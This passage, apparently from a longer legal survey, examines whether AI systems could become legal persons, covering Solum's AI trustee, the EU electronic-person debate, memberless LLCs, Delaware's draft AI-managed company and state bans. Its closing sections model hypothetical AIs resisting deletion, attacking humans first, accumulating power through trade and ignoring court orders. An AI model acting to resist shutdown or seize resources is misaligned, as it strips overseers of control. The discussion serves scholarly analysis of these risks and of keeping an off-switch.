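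Naffine takes the phrase "reasonable creature in being" from the old English definition of murder and uses it to mean a human being who has been born and has not yet died. She notes that killing a family pet is not murder, although it may damage someone's property. To include an AI in this category, someone would have to argue that the law protects human beings for some reason other than being human, such as their ability to suffer, and that the reason applies to the AI too.

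Naffine's responsible subject is a rational agent who understands rules and can answer for breaking them, so a baby does not qualify. An AI would qualify only if it acted for reasons and it made sense to blame it. Chesterman would also require it to experience the world and feel obligation. Kurki requires less, at least for punishment, because a fine could deter the share-trading AI in his example.

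Even purely formal personhood requires lawmakers to specify what the legal person is. A court can identify a ship by its hull, but one AI system may run on servers in several countries, and its developer may update it every month. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear when an update teaches the same AI something and when it replaces that AI with another. They see an advantage in fictional personhood because a statute can stipulate an answer, for example through the registration of particular software and a particular bank account.

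In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White distinguish between dependent and independent legal persons. A dependent person needs another legal person to exercise some or all of its legal capacities, as a child needs a guardian and a company needs its officers. An independent person, such as a competent adult, can act for itself. Chopra and White think a legislature could make an AI a dependent person without much difficulty. To be an independent person, an AI would have to be much more capable. For example, it would have to understand and respond to its legal obligations, and have the money to meet them.

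Idols, rivers and companies are all dependent persons, so these precedents support giving an AI a human guardian. They do not support letting it act alone, because the only independent persons so far have been human beings. There are also intermediate arrangements. In Kurki's scheme, for instance, an AI might make its own contracts while somebody else keeps the power to cancel them.

### Solum's trustee and Solum's plaintiff

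Solum imagined how an AI might gradually take over from a human trustee. At first a program invests the money, pays the beneficiaries and prepares the tax return, while the trustee checks its work. The program then becomes better than humans at investing, and people who set up trusts start instructing the trustee to follow its advice. One trustee can now look after tens of thousands of trusts, mostly by signing documents. Eventually somebody names the program as trustee instead of a human, perhaps to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes steal.

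American trust law already allows companies to be trustees, but they have human directors. Solum considered two objections to allowing the program to be one. The responsibility objection is that a trustee who invests carelessly has to repay the loss, and the program may have nothing to pay with. He answered that it could buy insurance. The punishment objection is harder to answer, since nobody can send a program to prison, but this may not matter much to someone who chose the program because it would not steal.

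The judgment objection is that a trustee may face a situation that the trust document does not cover or that calls for a moral decision. In 1992 this was a serious problem for AI, partly because of the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a program to work out which facts matter when circumstances change. Solum's answer was to limit the program to simple trusts and let a human take over when a decision required discretion. Whether that person is then the real trustee seems to depend on how often she has to step in. If she steps in once in ten years, she does not seem to be the trustee, just as a judge who approves an unusual sale does not become the trustee. But if she steps in every week, the program is more like her assistant.

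In Solum's other case, an AI claims constitutional rights for its own benefit, such as freedom of speech or the Thirteenth Amendment's protection against slavery and involuntary servitude. Solum discussed three objections to this claim.

- **An AI is not human.** Solum replied that this does not explain why only human beings should have the rights. People who met an AI that behaved as a person does might reasonably revise their idea of a person.
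- **An AI lacks something essential**, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings or free will. Solum thought that if an AI behaved in the right way, and cognitive science found that the processes behind its behaviour resembled human ones, people would have good reason to treat it as a person.
- **An AI should belong to whoever made it.** Solum compared it with a child, whom parents also make but do not own.

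The reply about what an AI lacks is the weakest, because an AI might behave like a person through quite different underlying processes, and so fail Solum's condition about those processes. He did not think any program of his time came close. Novelli and colleagues read him as finding that AI's lack of moral responsibility and human-like intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something) remained a significant barrier.

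The argument from fiction works well for an AI trustee, because the people who set up trusts can decide whether the program is useful and who should pay for its mistakes. The argument is much weaker for an AI that objects to being owned, because whether the arrangement is useful to other people hardly answers that objection.

### Should they, and must they?

Chesterman accepts the argument's conclusion. He thinks most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and none should do so now. He thinks existing law can already do most of what AI personality would be useful for. Software, for example, already makes contracts on behalf of people and companies. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and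 Thomas Grant had earlier warned that companies could use AI persons to avoid liability.

Chesterman also considers whether an AI might deserve personality for its own sake. He finds no evidence that any present system is conscious, and thinks that granting one rights now would mean mistaking fluent language for conscious experience. He would reconsider if such evidence emerged. His claim that "none must" therefore depends on what AI systems are like, which the fiction theory was supposed to make irrelevant.

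Jessica Berg's test for juristic personhood also separates usefulness from moral status. According to Kalantry's *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (2025), something can qualify either because it has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, or because its personhood would benefit humans and society. Kalantry concludes that AI systems currently meet neither condition, though she criticises the reasons that legislators in Idaho and Utah gave for banning AI personhood.

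Suppose a legislature makes an AI a person so that it can manage trusts, then repeals the law ten years later because ordinary companies do the job more cheaply. If the AI's personhood was only a convenience, the repeal does it no wrong, though the beneficiaries will need a new trustee. But if the AI has moral status, it may have a claim to some protection regardless of what managing trusts costs. The legislature could still repeal the law, but doing so might wrong the AI.

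An entity can have legal personhood without moral status, or the reverse. Solum notes that a corporation's legal right to free speech does not give it a moral right to speak, and that having a moral right does not automatically mean the law should provide a matching one. Alexander and colleagues observe that the law protects animals' welfare while classing them as objects, and Kurki's imagined Robot Welfare Act would do the same for robots.

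The legal philosopher John Finnis would object to treating the question as one of policy. Kurki cites his criticism of *Dred Scott* (1857), in which the United States Supreme Court held that black Americans could not be citizens. Finnis argues that law exists for the sake of persons, so judges should begin with a true account of who the persons are. Someone who thinks law and morality are separate can agree that the decision was morally wrong without agreeing that it was legally mistaken. On either view, the law's power to create persons for convenience does not give it authority to decide who matters morally.

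### Fictional personhood or legal identity?

Alexander and colleagues argue that fictional personhood would suit some future AI systems badly. Their argument doesn't assume that any AI will be conscious. They expect people to want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free. Since nobody can marry an object or leave it an inheritance, they think the law will become incoherent if it keeps classifying such robots as objects. They would still treat chatbots and other systems of 2025 as objects.

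They prefer to give the more humanlike systems what international law calls legal identity, which is official recognition that an individual exists as a person, usually through a birth certificate. The law creates a company, but a baby exists before anyone registers her birth. They think some AI systems might one day, like the baby, already exist as persons before the law recognizes them, and they give three main reasons why treating such systems like companies would be inadequate.

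One objection, called the non-identity problem, is that a company set up for an AI would not be the AI. In the same way, a man who runs an art supply shop through a company is not the company, and a court that dissolves it does not dissolve him. But the man can at least run his company, while an AI that was still legally an object would have no right to run anything. This is a good objection to the claim that putting a company around an AI gives the AI rights. It is weaker against a law that gives the AI itself a legal status, as Kurki's theory allows, because a legislature can remove a status without destroying the thing that had it.

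The derogability problem is that the state can limit or remove a fictional person's rights when policy requires. Courts can dissolve a company, or disregard its separate existence and make its owners pay. A right not to be a slave would give little protection if the state could remove it in the same way. The contrast with basic rights is not absolute, because Dartmouth College kept its charter against the legislature's wishes, and Alexander and colleagues accept that even an AI with legal identity might have its basic rights limited to protect humanity. But the reasons for taking a right away would still differ, since a government can close a company because it no longer serves a purpose, which would be a terrible reason to end someone's freedom.

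They also describe a wrong-rights problem, since the law withholds some rights, such as voting, from companies altogether. If companies could vote, a person who controlled fifty of them would have fifty extra votes. Legal identity would give an AI that was a member of the community the right kind of rights, but it would not by itself solve the problem of numbers. If an AI made fifty copies of itself, the registrar would have to decide whether to issue one certificate or fifty-one.

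## Which forms of AI personhood have been proposed, and would they work?

No AI system has yet become a legal person, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirms, but lawyers and politicians have proposed several ways to give one that status or to get a similar result through a company. The proposals differ in what the AI or its company could do, who would pay for harm, who could end the arrangement, and what problem it would solve.

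| Proposal | What could it do? | Who pays for harm? | Who can end it? | What problem would it solve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic person | Pay damages, perhaps deal with others itself | The robot, from insurance or a fund | Left open | Accidents that seem to be nobody's fault |
| Partial legal capacity | Make contracts for a person or company | That person or company | That person or company | Decisions that no human made |
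| Company with no members | Whatever a company can do | The company | Perhaps only a court | Letting software own and trade under existing law |
| Delaware's AI company | Run a business for one owner | The company, sometimes its owner | The owner, officials or a court | Testing AI-managed business under supervision |
| Private-law rights | Own, contract and sue for itself | The AI | Disputed | Conflict between humans and powerful AIs |

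### The electronic person

In February 2017, the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 for a resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked the European Commission to consider several options, including eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament was worried about accidents for which nobody seems to be at fault. For example, a hospital's delivery robot might learn a new route and knock over a patient, even though the manufacturer designed it carefully and the hospital maintained it properly. If the robot were a person, the patient could sue it.

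The robot would need money to pay her. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, both among Parliament's other options, could provide it, but they work just as well without giving the robot the new status. Car insurers, for example, pay injured pedestrians even though a car is not a legal person.

In April 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter to the Commission opposing the idea. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and they denied that victims would be unable to prove liability. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person would fit. A robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, such as those to dignity and pay, while a company or a trust needs human beings to direct it. The objection about companies and trusts repeats Savigny's requirement that human beings act for a juristic person, but lawmakers could drop that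 requirement. The signatories' case that nobody needs the new status is more convincing.

The EU never created electronic persons. An expert group advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that they were unnecessary, and Parliament itself agreed in 2020. The EU's 2024 product liability directive instead counts software as a product, and it lets a court presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it would give the patient a good chance of recovering damages from the robot's manufacturer.

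### A defendant with no money

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant made the best-known case against electronic persons in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that lawmakers could create such persons, but warned that manufacturers would use them to avoid paying for harm. One of their examples was the International Tin Council, which governments used to support the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and English courts held that its member states did not owe its debts. A robot's maker could avoid liability in the same way, leaving the victim with a judgment against a robot that had no money to pay her.

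Air Canada tried something similar without any statute. Its chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. In 2024 the airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. If the chatbot had been an electronic person with no money, Moffatt might have received nothing.

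A legislature could require every electronic person to hold a minimum sum, but it would have to estimate the possible harm in advance, and makers would lobby for a low figure. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner avoided this problem in *Digital Personhood?* (2018) by proposing only partial legal capacity for software, fitted to the particular risk. A program that makes its own decisions could make contracts for its principal, the person or company using it, but would own nothing. The principal would be liable for its mistakes much as an employer is liable for an employee's. Where many connected programs cause harm together and nobody can tell which one was responsible, an industry fund would pay.

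This answers the objection about empty accounts, because somebody with money is always responsible for the program. The program may not need legal capacity, though, since a statute could make the principal liable. Capacity might still help with contracts. Suppose a pharmacy's program orders ten thousand boxes of a drug instead of a hundred. If the program is only a tool, the order looks like the pharmacy's own, but if it is an agent, a court can ask whether the supplier should have realised that the program had no authority to buy so much.

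### The company with no members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern suggested in 2014 that software might not need a new status at all. His route uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of company whose owners are called members. Its internal rules are in an operating agreement, which the members can write largely as they like. The route has four steps:

1. A human founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
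2. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. She transfers money and other property to the company.
4. She resigns, leaving the company with no members and the program in control.

The program is still not a legal person, but it controls a company that is one and can own a warehouse or sue a customer. The company pays for any harm from its own assets, and no owner can close it.

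Whether the fourth step works depends on the statute. Under a model act that many American states have followed, an LLC dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that this is only a default rule, because the act does not list it among the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that courts were unlikely to read a grace period for finding a new member as permission to have none. The model act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it would be odd for such an agreement to govern a company without members. Scherer's reading seems more likely to win. But Bayern also proposed a second route, in which two LLCs become each other's only member and the human founders then resign.

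Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, thought Bayern was right about the law and found this alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies under software control would do best at crime and terrorism, because prison would not deter them and a company name would hide what they are. He also doubted that governments would stop them, because a company can move its registration to another state or country, and places that earn fees from registrations compete for them. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in corporate taxes and fees, roughly a third of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Argentina may become a competitor. President Javier Milei outlined "non-human corporations" in June 2026, according to Brakel's *Should AIs be people too?* (2026).

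### Delaware's draft, clause by clause

In the same month, a Delaware committee proposed the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage and a member would own. The proposal is a draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026).

Suppose a fruit wholesaler called Harbor wants an AI agent to trade surplus fruit. Under the draft, Harbor applies to a state committee, puts cash into a new AIC, registers the company's purpose and appoints the agent as manager. Harbor is the AIC's only member. The main chapter of the draft also allows individuals to be members, but the test programme admits only organisations. The AIC is legally separate from Harbor, so it owns the fruit and owes the growers. It is a dependent person, like any other company, except that software acts for it.

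The draft defines "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to the manager, but this does not give the agent much. The agent must follow the operating agreement and record its actions, but it cannot own the fruit, and Harbor may change its training. On what Kurki calls the Orthodox View, even one duty might make the agent a legal person, but nobody could collect damages from it. It also cannot sue anyone, since only Harbor may sue in the company's name. The bill's sponsors describe this differently. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that the company can sue "at the agent's direction".

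The draft also addresses the old problem that an artificial person has no mind. It presumes that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts. A court could therefore find that the company knew something without deciding whether software knows anything. But the presumption of knowledge is very broad, because an agent trained on much of the internet could derive a great many facts, including an obscure warning about one grower's pesticides.

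Now suppose the AIC has $2 million, and its fruit causes $10 million of harm to people who eat it. Being the member does not by itself make Harbor liable for the difference. The victims might argue that the AIC was only Harbor's agent or instrument, but the draft rules out that argument if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. Among other things, the AIC must have been able to pay its debts, and its assets must have exceeded its liabilities by more than a minimum set by Delaware's Secretary of State. Harbor is still liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that Harbor knew or should have known was outside its registered purpose.

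Another rule could undo much of this protection by requiring Harbor to add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised. Creditors can enforce that duty. Because the $10 million claim leaves the AIC with far more liabilities than assets, the rule, read literally, would require Harbor to cover the gap. Yet the draft also protects a member from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which rule prevails, and until then the extent of limited liability under the draft would be uncertain.

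Harbor can dissolve the AIC at any time. The AIC also dissolves if it has no member, which closes Bayern's first route. No AIC may be a member of another AIC, which makes his second route harder. An AIC might still try to buy the ordinary company that owns it, since the draft does not expressly forbid this, but officials could object that the purchase was outside the AIC's purpose. Officials can also suspend a test and order the AIC dissolved, and every applicant must swear that it is technically able to shut the agent down. Each test may last up to 24 months, and the programme ends after 30 months.

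### The argument over Delaware

John Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the project's public-private partnership, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that AI agents will do business whatever lawmakers decide, and that without a lawful way to operate, the agents will move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. An AIC has a registered name, a log of its actions and some money to pay claims. They make a reasonable case for a register and a capital requirement, but a weaker one for protecting Harbor, especially when one of the sponsors would chair the supervising committee and set the minimum capital.

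AI agents can already run a business without the new form. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. When a human manager negligently injures somebody, the victim can often sue the manager as well as the company. An AI manager has no savings to pay damages, so the victim loses a possible defendant.

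James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, objected on similar grounds. In a letter to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026, he warned that the plan could protect owners and investors from liability and asked for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. TechSpot says his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. It also reports that Andrew Baker, a Berkeley law professor, thought the liability shield too generous.

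Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, worry more about power than about unpaid damages. They argue that Delaware's form would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation, and that granting almost any rights would be a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, gives the example of election spending, which *Citizens United* protects for corporations. Hoel and Aguirre want humans to keep control of AI systems and courts to be able to read the systems' decisions.

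The claim that the agent inherits these rights is too strong. A chief executive who spends company money on an election advertisement is using the company's right, and the owner can dismiss her. Harbor could likewise replace its agent, and political spending would have to serve the business of trading fruit. But this control depends on Harbor monitoring the agent. A member with five hundred AICs may not read their logs, and Delaware could later loosen the rules once businesses depend on them. Hoel and Aguirre's warning therefore seems right in a weaker form, that owners may fail to control how agents use their companies' rights.

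Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the draft in Delaware's legislature as of 19 November. TechSpot cited a local report that a legislator was likely to introduce it in 2027.

### States that forbid it

Other states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho enacted the first in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Hoel and Aguirre counted at least four such states by November 2026. That March, Oklahoma's House passed a bill on the subject 94 to 2, and legislators in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri had proposed others. Utah's law also denies personhood to land, plants and the weather. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged the law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

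*Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that the debates in Idaho and Utah suggest legislators thought only human beings should be legal persons, and that extending personhood to anything else dilutes human rights. Taken literally, this view would also deny personhood to companies. Legislators elsewhere had a more practical aim, which was to stop companies from blaming their software, a concern Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also raise. A ban on AI personhood probably would not stop an AI-managed company like Delaware's, though, because the legal person is the company rather than the AI that manages it.

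In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, who runs The Harder Problem, criticises the bans for treating all future AI systems like present ones and setting no date for reconsideration. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some inner experience within a decade. He proposes that the bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. Rost overstates the problem when he calls the laws permanent, since any later legislature can repeal them, but an expiry date would at least make legislators vote on whether to keep them.

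His criticism is strongest against bills like Ohio's, which would declare that no AI system is conscious, because passing a law cannot make that true.

### Rights as a way to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving the AI itself rights in order to protect humans. They consider future AIs that are about as capable as people and have goals that conflict with human ones. Under present law, such an AI would own nothing, and its owner could delete it. They argue that this would put humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

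In an example with invented numbers, humans and AIs each get 3 if neither side attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. The humans do better by attacking whether the AIs are peaceful (4 instead of 3) or hostile (1 instead of 0). The AIs can reason the same way, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. Suppose an AI offers to design a better battery in return for a year of computing time. If it cannot enforce contracts, the buyer can take the design and withhold the computing time. If it cannot own anything, somebody else can take the computing time. With these rights, AIs and humans can make many small exchanges in which neither side risks much. A right not to be deleted would be less useful alone for this purpose, because it gives humans nothing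 in return and they might withdraw it as soon as they became frightened.

Suppose trade adds 2 to each side's payoff while peace lasts. Peace is now worth 5 to each side, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. However, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. Trade therefore makes peace stable if both sides expect it, but doesn't guarantee that they will expect it. The proposal also works only if the AI responds to such rights, as Dewey's test requires. An AI that wants nothing humans can sell has little reason to trade.

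A more serious objection is that trade could make the AI powerful. If it earns enough to buy factories and power stations, a surprise attack might be worth 6 to it instead of 4, and peace would no longer be its better option. Copying makes this worse because, as Brakel points out, an AI's copies would all have much the same interests. A strong enough AI could also ignore a court's judgment, because courts depend on somebody being able to enforce their orders.

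Economists would reply that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because the stronger side gains by concentrating on what it does best. But this only shows that trading is better than doing nothing, and an AI might gain more by taking the land and electricity that humans use. Salib and Goldstein accept that private-law rights would not solve every problem, and they also explore placing legal duties directly on AIs.

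Opponents of AI rights, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, fear that rights would prevent humans from switching off a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) answer that American law already balances one party's rights against another's safety. They think it would allow a reversible suspension, which stores the system so that someone can restart it, even if the AI had a right to continued existence. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. In Salib and Goldstein's game, suspension also gives the AI less reason to attack first than deletion does, because an AI that expects to run again loses less by submitting. But the AI would have to trust humans to restart it, and the switch would have to keep working after the AI could afford its own servers.
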